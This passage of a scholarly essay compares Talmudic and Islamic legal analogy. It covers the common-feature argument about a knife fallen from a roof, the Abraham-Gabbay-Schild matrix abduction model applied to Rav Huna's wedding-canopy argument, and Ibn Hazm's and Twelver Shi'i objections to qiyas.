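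The differences in the Mishnah show where a single model fails. If the Torah had mentioned only fire, nobody could safely have inferred that a person who digs a pit must pay, because fire spreads and a pit does not, and liability might apply only to things that move. According to the fourth-century sage Rava (5b), a jurist can use the pit and any one other head of damage to derive all the rest except horn.

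Rava does not say why he chose the pit, but perhaps he did so because it is the only head of damage in the Mishnah's list that does not move. If both models moved, an opponent could always argue that movement was the reason for liability. Models that differ widely share fewer features that he could cite in this way.

### The stone, the knife and the load

The Gemara (6a) asks what the Mishnah's statement of the common feature (*tzad ha-shaveh*) adds to the four heads. Abaye answers that it adds the case of a man who leaves a stone, a knife or a load on his roof, where an ordinary wind blows it off.

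If it hits something on the way down, the case is simply one of fire, because the wind carries the object as it carries a flame. The harder question is what happens if the object does damage after it has landed, for example if an animal cuts itself on the knife. The Gemara also assumes that the owner has abandoned the knife. (Samuel treated every such obstacle as a pit, abandoned or not, while Rav treated an obstacle that still had an owner as more like an ox.) The argument then runs as follows:

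1. *Inference from the pit.* The knife is a hazard from the moment it lies in the road, and someone was responsible for guarding it. The same is true of a pit, so the owner of the knife must pay.
2. *Refutation.* A pit does damage without help from any outside force, but the knife needed the wind to get there.
3. *Inference from fire.* Fire also needs the wind, and the person who lit it still has to pay.
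4. *Refutation.* It is in the nature of fire to travel and do damage, but the knife is lying still.
5. *Return to the pit.* A pit lies still too, and the person responsible for it has to pay.
6. *Common feature.* The pit and fire differ in both respects, yet both lead to liability. They have in common that they tend to do damage and that someone has to guard them. This is also true of the knife, so its owner must pay.

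| Feature | Pit | Fire | Fallen knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does damage without an outside force | Yes | No | No |
| Travels and does damage | No | Yes | No |
| Tends to do damage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone is responsible for guarding it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| That person must pay | Yes | Yes | Yes, by inference |

Each refutation offers a rival explanation for the ruling in one model, based on a feature that the other model lacks. But people are liable in the other model too. The shared feature that remains after both refutations is the basis of the ruling, or at least the best candidate for it. The rabbis find it by comparing cases, much as the philosopher John Stuart Mill later proposed finding a cause by looking for what otherwise different instances of an effect have in common.

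No one asks why the law should hold people responsible for hazards in their care. A reason is easy to suggest, but the argument would work just as well if no one could suggest one. This is useful in a legal system where God often gives rulings without reasons.

Other sages applied the same cycle to new cases, with the ox in place of fire. Rava discussed an obstacle that people and animals kick along the road, which differs from a pit because leaving it there was not the sole cause of the damage. Ravina, a later sage, discussed a wall that falls into the street after the authorities' deadline for pulling it down, which differs from a pit because it was not dangerous when built. In both cases, the ox is used to answer this objection. The next objection is that an ox walks about, and the argument returns to the pit.

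In Rav Adda bar Ahavah's case, people may empty their gutters or sweep out their cellars into the street in winter but not in summer, yet they must pay for any damage in either season. The case of the pit alone cannot establish liability for the permitted winter act, because the digger had no right to dig the pit. But the owner of an ox also pays for the damage it does, although keeping an ox is lawful. The comparison shows that a person may owe compensation for damage caused by something he was entitled to do.

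### Where a common feature can fail

The cycle rules out only features that differ between the models. If the models share another feature that the new case lacks, an opponent can argue that the ruling depends on it, and neither model provides a counterexample.

The Talmud's own example is horn, which Rava held cannot be derived from the other heads because all of them are mu'ad from the start, meaning that people expect them to do damage. An owner has no such expectation of an ox that has never gored. Adding more of the other heads does not help, since they all share this feature, so the Torah had to mention horn explicitly. Others replied that the intent of a goring ox makes the owner's liability greater, so even horn could be derived. The Gemara records both views without choosing between them. Objections based on a feature that all the models share are also central to a well-known argument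 over whether a wedding canopy can effect betrothal.

Another weakness of the method is that the same ruling can have more than one cause, as Muslim jurists pointed out in their own disputations. Adding a third model does not necessarily fix this. Sefaria justifies the inference by the principle that different causes have different effects, so cases with the same ruling must share its cause. But perhaps the digger of a pit pays because his hazard needs no outside force, and the person who lights a fire pays because his hazard travels. Neither reason would then make the owner of the fallen knife liable. The cycle shows that neither feature is necessary for liability, but each could still be the reason for it in its own case. Mill acknowledged the same gap in his method. The Talmudic argument is persuasive here mainly because a single rule about dangerous things is simpler than two unrelated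 ones.

Even a sound common feature may leave the details of the ruling open. The Gemara asks why the Torah mentions all the heads of damage if a jurist could derive most of them, and answers that each has its own rules. The person responsible for a pit does not pay for objects that break in it. The person who lights a fire does not pay for hidden goods, such as valuables inside a haystack. Rabbi Judah disagreed on both points. Tooth and foot carry no liability on public ground.

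Suppose the fallen knife breaks a jar. The owner should pay if the common feature is now a rule in its own right, but not if the knife counts as a kind of pit. On one reading, the medieval jurist Asher ben Yehiel (d. 1327) took the second view, holding that the comparison with fire only removes an objection to the original inference from the pit, which then stands together with the pit's exemptions.

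Michael Abraham's *The Casuistic Structure of the Talmud* describes the broader disagreement behind this question, between positivists, who apply general rules to cases, and casuists, who judge each case separately and reason mainly by analogy. Once the common feature was found, a positivist could forget about the pit and fire, but a casuist would have to keep returning to them.

### From particular cases to explicit concepts

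The Mishnah discusses oxen, pits and fires, while the Gemara analyses them in terms of intent, pleasure, frequency and outside force. In *Talmudic Reasoning*, Moscovitz (2002) traces this kind of change across the main works of rabbinic law. He argues that the rabbis at first expressed the law mostly through rulings on particular cases and over time developed explicit concepts and principles, many of them highly abstract. He also uses the degree of abstraction to help date the anonymous passages of the Babylonian Talmud.

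A debate over a squatter (Bava Kamma 20a–21a) illustrates the process. Rav Hisda, a Babylonian sage, asked whether a man who lives in someone else's house without the owner's knowledge must pay rent. The Gemara sorts the possibilities by benefit and loss. If the house was not for rent and the squatter could have stayed elsewhere for free, he gained nothing and the owner lost nothing, so he owes nothing. If the house was for rent and the squatter normally rents, he gained and the owner lost, so he owes rent. In the difficult case, the house was not for rent but the squatter would otherwise have paid for lodging. The Gemara describes this case as "this one benefits and that one does not lose."

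Rami bar Hama, another Babylonian sage, thought that the Mishnah had already settled the question. Under its rule, if an animal eats food left on public ground, the animal's owner pays only what he saved on feed. Rami bar Hama regarded food left in the street as already lost, so in this case too, one person benefited and the other lost nothing. He concluded that the squatter should also pay. Rava objected that the owner of the food did lose something, so the two cases were different.

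A ruling about cattle feed can serve as a precedent for a seemingly unrelated question about housing if someone describes both in terms of benefit and loss. Rabbis must then decide whether a particular case falls under those concepts. In an essay presented in the Katz Center's *Ox and Pit and Tooth and Fire*, Daniel Reifman finds that rabbis disputed the scope of almost every legal concept in the Talmud. He also asks whether the earlier, concrete rulings were meant to convey general principles or only to govern the situations they describe. If they were meant only for those situations, later rabbis who drew principles from them were making new law, not just explaining the old.

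### The common feature and the effective cause

Sefaria calls the common feature the cause of liability, and it works much like the effective cause in qiyas. The main difference is that a Muslim jurist who infers a cause usually has to show that it fits a purpose of the law, while the rabbis in the discussion of the fallen knife only have to show that the feature survives a comparison of cases.

Objecting to an analogy is also easier in the Talmud. Al-Juwayni insisted that anyone who alleges a difference between two cases must prove that it matters. In the discussion of the knife, an objector only has to name the difference, without explaining why an outside force should affect liability. The other side must then find a model that lacks the special feature, which leads the rabbis to test the proposed rule against more cases.

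Both traditions assumed that a list in an authoritative text contains nothing unnecessary. The Malikis used this assumption to narrow the cause of the ruling on the four foods to their being staples. The Gemara left the common feature of the heads of damage unchanged and assigned each head its own exemptions.

Those exemptions raise the problem that Muslim jurists discussed as the restriction of a cause. An ox that eats vegetables in the street has the common feature, since it tends to do damage and its owner should guard it, yet the owner does not pay for the vegetables. A jurist who allowed no exceptions would have to add "except for tooth and foot on public ground" to the definition of the feature. The rabbis left the definition unchanged and relied on the Torah for the exception.

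## A matrix model of Talmudic inference

The cycle of inference, refutation and common feature is regular enough to write as a procedure. Abraham, Gabbay and Schild proposed one, *matrix abduction*, in *Analysis of the Talmudic Argumentum A Fortiori Inference Rule* (2009). Abduction is inference to the best explanation of the known facts. They put the known rulings in a table of ones and zeros, with a blank for the unknown ruling. They fill the blank first with 1 and then with 0, and ask which completed table has the simpler explanation. If neither does, the question stays open.

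Michael Abraham teaches at Bar-Ilan University's Institute for Advanced Torah Studies, and Dov Gabbay and Uri Schild are computer scientists. They built the model on a single passage of the Babylonian Talmud, Kiddushin 5a–b. They set out the model's rules in a Hebrew companion article, whose first part is *The Logical Hermeneutic Principles as the Cornerstones of Non-Deductive Inferences* (2009).

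The passage concerns the two stages of a Jewish marriage. Betrothal (*kiddushin*) already binds the couple legally, and marriage completes the bond. A man can betroth a woman by money, a document or intercourse. Either the *huppah* (wedding canopy) or intercourse completes a marriage. Rav Huna, a third-century Babylonian sage, held that the canopy can also effect betrothal.

### A two-by-two table

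Rav Huna began with a kal va-chomer. Money cannot complete a marriage, yet it effects betrothal. The canopy can complete a marriage, so it should surely effect betrothal too. In the table, 1 means that an act achieves a result and 0 that it does not:

| | Marriage | Betrothal |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 0 | 1 |
| Canopy | 1 | ? |

If the blank is 1, a single hidden property, present in different amounts, explains the whole table. Money has one unit of it and the canopy has two. Betrothal requires one unit and marriage two. Money therefore achieves only betrothal, and the canopy achieves both.

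If the blank is 0, money achieves only betrothal and the canopy achieves only marriage. A single property can't explain this pattern, because the canopy would need more of it than money to complete a marriage, and less of it than money to fail at betrothal. The pattern therefore requires two properties, one for each result. One property is simpler than two, so the blank should be 1.

Abraham and his co-authors call these hidden properties "microscopic parameters" and compare them to mass, which physicists infer from how bodies fall. A parameter corresponds to a jurist's candidate for the operative feature, the property of money or the canopy that gives it its legal effect. The table shows how many such features an explanation needs and how much of each an act must have, but not what the features are.

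### How the model measures simplicity

For larger tables, the authors draw a diagram with one point for each result. If every act that achieves a harder result also achieves an easier one, an arrow leads from the harder to the easier. Two results with identical columns share a point. The authors then compare the two fillings on five measures, and on each of them a lower number is better:

- **Parameters:** how many hidden properties the explanation needs.
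- **Changes of direction:** how often a route through the diagram switches between following the arrows and going against them, counted for the pair of points where this number is highest.
- **Parts:** how many disconnected pieces the diagram has.
- **Points:** how many distinct results remain after identical columns merge.
- **Highest level:** the largest amount of any parameter that the explanation needs. Only one parameter may go above 1.

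A filling wins if it is better on at least one of the first four measures and worse on none. The fifth measure, the highest level, counts only when the first four are equal. The blank stays undecided if all five are equal or if the first four conflict, regardless of how many favor each side. The filling 0 can also win, which would count as proof that the act does not achieve the result.

The first version of the model used only the number of parameters and the highest level. With those two measures, the first refutation of Rav Huna would have proved that the canopy *cannot* effect betrothal, whereas a refutation in the Talmud only removes the proof that it can. The other three measures were added to get the right answer.

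### The wedding canopy argument

The argument in Kiddushin has eleven steps:

1. Rav Huna infers from money, as above, that the canopy effects betrothal.
2. *Refutation.* Money can redeem consecrated property and the second tithe (produce set aside to be eaten in Jerusalem), and the canopy cannot.
3. Intercourse completes a marriage, as the canopy does, and it also effects betrothal. By binyan av, the canopy should too.
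4. *Refutation.* Intercourse also acquires a levirate widow, a childless man's widow whom his brother may marry. The canopy does not.
5. Money and intercourse have different special powers, and both effect betrothal. Neither special power can be what matters, so their common feature extends to the canopy.
6. *Refutation.* Money and intercourse both bring a substantial benefit, and the canopy does not.
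7. A document brings no such benefit. It cannot complete a marriage, yet it effects betrothal, so the canopy should too.
8. *Refutation.* A document can also dissolve a marriage.
9. Money, intercourse and a document together have a common feature that extends to the canopy.
10. *Refutation.* All three can sometimes operate against the woman's will, and the canopy never does.
11. Rav Huna replies that money does so only when it acquires a Hebrew maidservant, never in marriage.

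The complete table looks like this:

| | Marriage | Betrothal | Redemption | Levirate widow | Benefit | Divorce | Against her will |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 (step 10), 0 (step 11) |
| Canopy | 1 | ? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intercourse | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Document | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The next table gives the scores at each step. The first number in each pair is for filling the blank with 1 and the second is for filling it with 0.

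| Step | Parameters | Changes of direction | Parts | Points | Highest level | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | Yes |
| 2 and 8 | 2, 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 2 | 3, 2 | 2, 1 | Undecided |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | Yes |
| 4 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | Undecided |
| 5 | 2, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 4, 4 | 3, 2 | Yes |
| 6 | 2, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, 4 | 3, 2 | Undecided |
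| 9 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 6, 6 | 3, 3 | Yes |
| 10 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 7, 6 | 4, 3 | Undecided |
| 11 | 4, 4 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 7, 7 | 3, 3 | Yes |

At step 2, the new redemption column has 1 for money and 0 for the canopy. If the canopy does not effect betrothal, the betrothal column matches it, so the two results merge into one point and the diagram has no change of direction. But the diagram is in two parts, because nothing connects marriage to the other results. If the canopy does effect betrothal, the diagram is connected but has an extra point and a change of direction. Since each filling has an advantage, the argument no longer proves that the canopy effects betrothal.

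At step 5, filling the blank with 1 makes betrothal easier than every other result. The arrows from marriage and redemption both lead to betrothal, so a route between those two changes direction once. Filling the blank with 0 makes betrothal easier than redemption and acquiring a levirate widow, but not easier than marriage. The route from redemption to marriage then has to pass through betrothal and the levirate widow, changing direction at each.

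At step 6, benefit belongs to money and intercourse but not to the canopy. The betrothal column has the same pattern when the blank is 0, so benefit and betrothal merge and 0 gains an advantage in points. In ordinary words, benefit may be why money and intercourse effect betrothal. Rav Huna's last reply changes a single cell, so the betrothal column no longer matches the column for acting against the woman's will, and 0 loses its advantage.

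The model agrees with the Gemara at all eleven steps. (The Gemara goes on to record a dispute between Abaye and Rava over Rav Huna's original inference.)

### One procedure for three rules

Kal va-chomer and binyan av differ by one cell of the matrix. Money does not complete a marriage, so its row begins with 0 and the inference is a kal va-chomer. Intercourse does, so its row begins with 1 and the inference is a binyan av. An inference from a common feature combines two such rows and adds a column for each source case's special power. The two inferences it combines may be two kal va-chomers, two binyan avs, or one of each. All three combinations are valid in the model, but a different measure decides each one: connected parts for two kal va-chomers, points for two binyan avs, and changes of direction for the mixture.

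Treating the table as a whole also explains why the sages almost always abandoned a kal va-chomer after one refutation. Redemption shows that money is not always weaker than the canopy. But Rav Huna could have started from the results instead, arguing that betrothal is easier than marriage because money achieves only betrothal. The canopy achieves marriage, so it should also achieve betrothal. Redemption does not affect this version of the argument. In the model, however, both versions depend on the same four cells, so they are a single inference and one refutation defeats it.

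Rabbi Tarfon's argument about the goring ox is an exception, since he did turn it around after the Sages answered him. Abraham and his co-authors correctly explain that such cases involve a third value, here the half payment. With only ones and zeros in a two-by-two table, the rows can be ranked whenever the columns can. With a half payment, one can sometimes be ranked when the other cannot. Suppose the ox's owner pays half for goring on the injured party's property. The law is then still at least as strict there as on public ground for every kind of damage. But horn is no longer at least as serious as tooth and foot everywhere, because tooth and foot require full payment on that property. Rabbi Tarfon's second argument therefore rules out a half payment, and his first does not.

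### Who fills in the table

Before the procedure becomes mechanical, someone must choose the rows and columns and decide what counts as 1. These choices can reverse the answer even when the facts stay the same. Suppose the first column records "leaves the marriage incomplete" instead of "completes the marriage". Money now has 1 in that column and the canopy has 0. Filling the blank with 0 makes the two columns identical, which gives the simplest possible diagram. The model's answer is therefore that the canopy does *not* effect betrothal.

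The paper addresses this problem by requiring all the columns to point in a common direction, which here is the creation of a marital bond. It also gives an example with no common direction. Ruthie likes jazz and hates literary fiction, and Esther hates jazz, so Esther must hate fiction all the more. This has the form of a kal va-chomer, but nobody would accept it, because a taste for jazz has no evident connection with a taste for fiction. The table does not show whether such a connection exists. According to the paper, the sages usually assume that the subjects are connected when three rulings are available. That assumption comes from a judgement about the law, which someone must make before applying the model.

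The result also depends on when a jurist begins a new table. At step 3 the paper uses only intercourse and the canopy, leaving out money. If it had kept money and its power of redemption, a filling of 1 would be better on connected parts and a filling of 0 on changes of direction, so the answer would be undecided. Adding the column for the levirate widow would then change the answer to yes. But that column is an objection to arguing from intercourse, and an objection should not strengthen the conclusion it attacks. One could reasonably reply that the Gemara starts afresh at this point. However, the paper merges the two versions of kal va-chomer on the opposite principle, that an explanation must cover all the data.

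A jurist has to propose a common feature before the matrix procedure can support it, as the case in Bava Kamma of a knife that falls from a roof shows. The table has rows for the pit, fire and the knife, and columns for the pit's special feature (it needs no outside force), fire's special feature (it travels), the feature all three share (someone must guard them) and liability. If the knife's owner is liable, the liability column matches the shared feature's column, and the diagram has three points instead of four. The model therefore yields liability, as the Gemara does. Without the shared feature's column, the diagram has the same shape whether the owner is liable or exempt, so the model gives no answer.

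The hidden parameters do not identify that feature afterwards either. For step 5, the paper gives two equally simple explanations, and in both the canopy effects betrothal. In one, the parameter behind betrothal has level 1 in money, 2 in the canopy and 3 in intercourse. In the other, it has level 1 in the canopy, 2 in intercourse and 3 in money. A scholar trying to identify the parameter would therefore look for something weakest in money under the first explanation, but strongest in money under the second.

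The model assumes that the simpler explanation is more likely to be right. The paper defends this assumption with Occam's razor, the preference for explanations that posit fewer causes, and points out that scientists generalise in the same way. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a physicist who infers that a book will fall can drop the book, whereas nobody can observe the missing ruling about the canopy. A lawgiver may also have had two separate reasons for two rulings. The only available test is whether the model accepts and rejects the same arguments as the rabbis did, so it is a theory of how they reasoned rather than of what the law requires.

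### How well it fits other arguments

Agreement with the canopy passage is weak evidence, because the authors chose their measures while working through it. According to the publisher's synopsis of their book *Non-deductive Inferences in the Talmud* (2010), the model explains all the major instances of these rules in the Talmud. Some of the arguments in Bava Kamma fit, including the case of the knife. The model also leaves liability for horn undecided when every other head of damage is forewarned and a first goring is not. This matches Rava's view that the Torah had to mention horn explicitly, but not the view of those who thought horn could be derived.

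The second part of *Logical Hermeneutical Principles as the Building Blocks of Non-Deductive Inferences* discusses a more demanding test, the view of Rabbi Judah. In a few passages he rejects a common feature because each model case has some severity of its own, even if the two severities differ. The other sages did not accept this objection, which would defeat nearly every common-feature argument. The article suggests that Rabbi Judah gave the highest level the same weight as the other measures. This would leave the matter undecided at step 5, since a filling of 0 needs a level of only 2 and a filling of 1 needs 3. The article concludes that he would reject a common feature whenever at least one of its two inferences is a binyan av, and reports that the passages in tractates Makkot and Ketubot agree.

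Their own figures support this explanation only for the mixed type. When both inferences are binyan avs, a filling of 1 needs a highest level of 2 and a filling of 0 needs 3, so the extra weight would favour the common feature and Rabbi Judah should have accepted it.

The traditional view that kal va-chomer is stronger than binyan av is also hard to explain with the model. The first version of the rules accounted for it, because saving a whole parameter matters more than lowering a level. After the authors added the other measures, binyan av also had the advantage on the number of points, and the difference in strength no longer followed from the rules. They offer two explanations, that parameters matter most or that two advantages are better than one. The second fits poorly with a procedure that otherwise does not count advantages.

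They also acknowledge an exception in Bava Metzia 41b, where the Gemara seems to weigh one refutation against another. The model cannot do this, since any conflict between the measures ends in "undecided".

### Criticism and later work

The main theoretical challenge is whether kal va-chomer needs a model of this kind. In *A Fortiori Logic* (2013), a survey with a chapter on Abraham, Gabbay and Schild, Sion holds that the argument is deductive. In his standard form, P is more R than Q, and Q is R enough to be S, so P is R enough to be S. In Rav Huna's case, the canopy has more legal power than money, and money has enough to effect betrothal, so the canopy does too. Abraham, Gabbay and Schild argue that a kal va-chomer cannot be deductive because the rabbis refuted so many of them. But those refutations challenged the ranking of the two cases, not the form of the argument.

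The disagreement is mostly about where to put the uncertain step. Rav Huna's only evidence that the canopy has more of the relevant power than money is that it completes a marriage and money does not. Sion's form shows what follows from that ranking. The matrix model is meant to establish when a few rulings justify the ranking itself, which is what the rabbis argued about.

Later mathematical work has concentrated on the number of parameters. Laufer and Gabbay (2015), in *Topological Aspects of Matrix Abduction 1*, restate the model in terms of partially ordered sets, in which some pairs of items can be ranked and others cannot. They call the smallest number of parameters the "Kal Vachomer Dimension" and prove bounds on it. Gabbay and Bessos (2015), in *Topological Aspects of Matrix Abduction 2*, prove that computing one of the criteria exactly is NP-complete, which means no known method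 is fast for every large table. They also offer a faster approximate method. The difficulty hardly matters for Talmudic tables, which have only a handful of rows.

Gabbay and Bessos also contrast the model with methods that fill a blank by copying the most similar case. Under matrix abduction, the answer in the canopy argument is withdrawn five times. Copying the act most like the canopy would give a yes at every step, whatever objections had been raised, because money, intercourse and a document all effect betrothal.

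*A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) instead treats kal va-chomer as a rule of inference in a logic of obligations and permissions. Its example is the derivation of the prohibition on marrying one's daughter.

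## Where analogy is rejected, barred or overridden

Some Muslim jurists rejected analogy (qiyas) altogether. Others accepted it but kept it out of certain subjects, as the rabbis did with their own inferences. The Hanafis also set an analogy aside when they thought another ruling had better support.

### Ibn Hazm's case against qiyas

The Zahiris, who limited the rule on unequal exchange to the six goods in the hadith, took their method from Dawud ibn Khalaf (d. 884). Their best-known writer was Ibn Hazm (994–1064) of Muslim Spain. Abdallah (1985), in *Notes on Ibn Hazm's Rejection of Analogy (Qiyas)*, counts about 448 pages against analogy and similar methods in Ibn Hazm's *al-Ihkam* alone.

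Ibn Hazm's argument against analogy began with the claim that the texts are complete. In Qur'an 5:3, God tells the believers that He has perfected their religion. According to other verses, He created everything on earth for people and has explained in detail what He forbids them. Ibn Hazm concluded that nothing is forbidden or required unless God or the Prophet has forbidden or commanded it by name. As El-Tobgui explains in *The Epistemology of Qiyas and Ta'lil* (2000), Ibn Hazm thought this rule settled every case that could arise before the Day of Judgement. On this view, a jurist who forbids a new kind of transaction by analogy replaces God's permission with his own prohibition.

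Ibn Hazm's rule that anything not prohibited is lawful is a good answer to the usual argument for qiyas, that a finite number of texts cannot cover an unlimited number of cases. Under his rule, a short list of prohibitions can cover them all. But his opponents thought a prohibition could apply to cases its text does not name, so they disagreed with him about which cases are lawful by default.

Ibn Hazm argued that people can only follow a law if its words have their ordinary meanings. Some early jurists had derived a minimum bride-price by analogy with the minimum value for theft. He ridiculed the idea that a lawgiver who wanted to set a minimum bride-price would announce only the minimum for theft and expect his listeners to connect the two.

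Ibn Hazm's opponents pointed to Qur'an 17:23, which tells believers not to say "fie" to their parents. The verse does not mention beating them, yet everyone agrees that this is forbidden too. He answered that the same passage commands kindness to parents, and beating them is not kind. He treated pork similarly. The Qur'an names only the flesh of the pig, but adds that "it" is filth. He argued that "it" refers to the nearest noun, the pig, so the prohibition includes the fat.

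In both cases he reached the usual ruling by reading the text closely. Elsewhere his method had odd results. One hadith forbids a man to urinate in standing water and then wash in it. In *al-Muhalla*, his main work on the rules of law, Ibn Hazm held that the man who urinated may not wash there but anyone else may. If the urine runs into the water from outside, even he may use it, as long as the water has not visibly changed. A jurist who considered the purpose of the prohibition would be unlikely to draw these distinctions.

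Ibn Hazm refused to ask that question, because his second premise was that God's rulings have no causes. He held that a cause necessarily produces its effect, as fire causes burning, and that nothing can compel God. In his view, God may state a *reason* for a ruling, but it applies only where He states it. In Qur'an 20:12, God tells Moses to take off his shoes because he is in the sacred valley of Tuwa. Nobody infers from this that visitors must go barefoot in Mecca, Medina or Jerusalem, although these places are holy too.

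He also argued from an infinite regress. If God made a ruling because of some cause, He either had a further cause for choosing that cause or did not. The series has to end somewhere, so God decides at least some things without a cause, and He may decide His rulings that way too. This shows only that rulings could lack causes. The example of Moses is more persuasive, although an opponent could answer that the cause was God's presence in the valley when He spoke, rather than holiness in general.

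The third premise was that conjecture is not law. The Qur'an criticises people who follow conjecture (53:23) or call things lawful or unlawful without God's permission (10:59). Ibn Hazm thought the schools' disagreements about causes showed that they were only guessing. He conceded that God could have commanded people to use qiyas. But since the Qur'an forbids anyone to say things about God without knowledge, the default permission does not cover qiyas, and a jurist would need a specific command to use it, which Ibn Hazm did not find.

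He added that the analogists were inconsistent. They required expiation from someone who deliberately breaks a fast by eating, by analogy with breaking it by intercourse, but not from someone who deliberately spoils a prayer. They prescribed amputation for a thief but not for a man who seizes property openly. The Qur'an calls the Prophet's wives the mothers of the believers, yet no jurist concluded that believers may not marry these women's daughters. An analogist can usually reply that the cause is missing in the second case, but the examples show that jurists passed over many possible analogies, often without giving a reason.

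One of his arguments is mistaken. He wrote that everyone agrees qiyas could not supply the whole law, and that what is true of the whole must be true of each part. But qiyas could supply part of the law without supplying all of it, just as every storey of a building except the lowest rests on another storey.

### Stated and certain causes in Twelver Shi'ism

Twelver Shi'is, the largest branch of Shi'ism, believe that the right to interpret Islam passed from Muhammad to twelve Imams, Ali and eleven of his descendants. In several reports, the Imams condemn qiyas. In one, Aban ibn Taghlib asks the sixth Imam, Ja'far al-Sadiq (d. 765), what a man owes for cutting off a woman's finger. Al-Sadiq answers that he owes ten camels for one finger, twenty for two and thirty for three, but only twenty for four.

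Aban protests that the amount should not go down. Ja'far explains that a woman receives the same compensation as a man until it reaches a third of the full blood money of a hundred camels, and half as much as a man above that. Four fingers would come to forty camels, which is over a third, so she receives twenty. He rebukes Aban for using qiyas and warns that it destroys religion. Malik's *Muwatta* records nearly the same conversation between two Sunni scholars in Medina, in which one asks his questioner whether he comes from Iraq, the region known for such reasoning.

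The example is a serious challenge to a fortiori inference. Few such inferences seem safer than the one that four lost fingers deserve at least as much compensation as three. Even the rabbis' *dayyo* rule, which limits the conclusion of such an inference to the amount in the original case, would give thirty camels. The inference fails because a second rule takes effect at a threshold that comparing the injuries could not reveal.

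Twelver jurists objected to causes that a jurist infers without being certain, but unlike Ibn Hazm, they did not conclude that rulings have no causes. *Ma'alim al-Din*, a textbook by Hasan ibn Zayn al-Din (d. 1602), reports that they almost unanimously rejected such inferred causes but disagreed about causes that a text states. Al-Sharif al-Murtada (d. 1044) apparently refused to extend a ruling to new cases even when the text stated its cause. Al-Muhaqqiq al-Hilli (d. 1277) allowed the extension if the context showed that nothing else mattered to the ruling, and called the result a demonstration. His nephew al-Allama al-Hilli (d. 1325) required only that the text state the cause and that the jurist know it is present in the new case.

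Al-Muhaqqiq's condition is sensible, because a stated cause may be only part of the cause. A doctor who tells a patient to avoid a dish "because it is salty" may be thinking of this patient's blood pressure. According to Iqra Online, Shi'i theorists discuss this problem at length, and also ask whether a stated cause is only the wisdom behind the ruling. Sunni works cover the problem much less.

Twelver jurists also discount details that obviously do not matter, a practice they call *ilgha al-khususiyya*. If a report tells someone to wash an impurity off his hand twice, ordinary listeners understand that the same applies to his foot. Sunni jurists would treat this as refining the cause. Twelver jurists use the method more cautiously and seldom extend the special rules for washing certain utensils.

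### Whether a probable cause is enough

In *The Economy of Certainty* (a 1984 dissertation, published as a book in 2013), Zysow regards certainty as the main dividing line in Islamic legal theory. Some theories required certainty in every detail of the law, and he places the Zahiris and, for much of their history, the Twelvers in this group. Theories that accepted probability were historically dominant and include those of the four surviving Sunni schools.

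The Sunni defence of analogy separates the ruling from the duty to act on it. A jurist may be only fairly confident that intoxication is the cause of the ban on wine. But if God has commanded him to act on his best judgement, he can be certain that he ought to act on that judgement. Al-Shafi'i compared the jurist to someone who has to pray towards Mecca but cannot see it. He does his duty by looking for signs such as the stars and facing the way they indicate. Judges also convict on the word of two witnesses who might be lying, and a man who sees a wall leaning over him moves away without proof that it will fall.

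These comparisons answer the charge that acting on probability is irrational. They do not show that God wants jurists to find laws this way, since Ibn Hazm could reply that a text expressly tells judges to accept two witnesses. The defenders therefore needed evidence for qiyas itself, and using probable evidence would have been circular. *Four Scholars on the Authoritativeness of Sunni Juridical Qiyas* (Haram, 1988) traces their efforts from al-Shafi'i to al-Ghazali, al-Razi and al-Amidi.

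Much of the argument was about the Prophet's Companions. Defenders of qiyas claimed that the Companions had agreed to use it, and cited a letter in which the caliph Umar tells a governor to learn which matters are alike and judge by analogy. Abdallah reports that Ibn Hazm rejected the letter because its transmitters were weak or unknown. Ibn Hazm accepted that the Companions gave personal opinions, but not that they regarded these opinions as binding law.

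Ibn Hazm's own position has a similar difficulty. He relied on many hadith that only one person transmitted at some stage, and most Sunni theorists considered such reports only probable. He had to maintain that a report passed down by reliable transmitters gives certain knowledge. If he was wrong about that, he too was following probability, and the disagreement was only over how much probability to allow.

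The Sunni approach leaves several probable answers to one question. As Zysow explains, consensus restored some certainty by identifying one of them as correct. A more radical doctrine also restored some certainty, by treating every qualified jurist as right in matters of probability.

### Subjects closed to extension

Jurists who accepted qiyas still could not use it when they did not know the cause of a rule. Nobody knows why the dawn prayer has two units and the noon prayer four, so a jurist cannot work out how many units a new prayer should have. Hanafis treated one of their own rules the same way. Relying on a hadith, they held that a person who laughs aloud during prayer must repeat both the ritual washing and the prayer. Laughter does not normally affect ritual purity, so they did not extend the rule to someone who laughs outside prayer, or even during a funeral prayer, which has no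 bowing or prostration.

The Hanafis also barred qiyas from expiations and from the fixed punishments (*hudud*) that the texts set for a few offences such as theft. They argued that no one can discover by reason why an offence deserves eighty lashes and not seventy. They also argued that an inferred cause is always open to doubt, and cited the maxim that judges should avert fixed punishments when there is doubt. Shafi'is replied that testimony is open to doubt too, yet judges punish on the basis of it.

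The Shafi'i and Hanafi schools disagreed about whether a deliberate killer owes expiation. Qur'an 4:92 requires it from someone who kills a believer by mistake. Shafi'is inferred that a deliberate killer needs it even more. Hanafis answered that expiation is partly an act of worship, and that deliberate murder may be too serious for it to remove.

The rabbis had a similar rule, that no one is punished on the basis of an inference (*ein onshin min ha-din*). Leviticus 20:17 prescribes a punishment for a man who has intercourse with his father's daughter or his mother's daughter. According to the Talmud (Makkot 5b), this wording covers only half-sisters. The offence with a full sister is surely at least as grave, but the rabbis would not derive its punishment by *kal va-chomer*. They relied instead on the end of the verse, which mentions "his sister" again.

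The same page also discusses false witnesses, on whom Deuteronomy 19:19 imposes whatever they plotted to do to the accused. If other witnesses expose the plot after the court has sentenced the accused to death but before his execution, the false witnesses are executed. One sage taught that they are not executed if the accused has already been put to death. His father objected that the offence is worse when the plot succeeds, and the sage replied that his father had taught him not to punish by inference.

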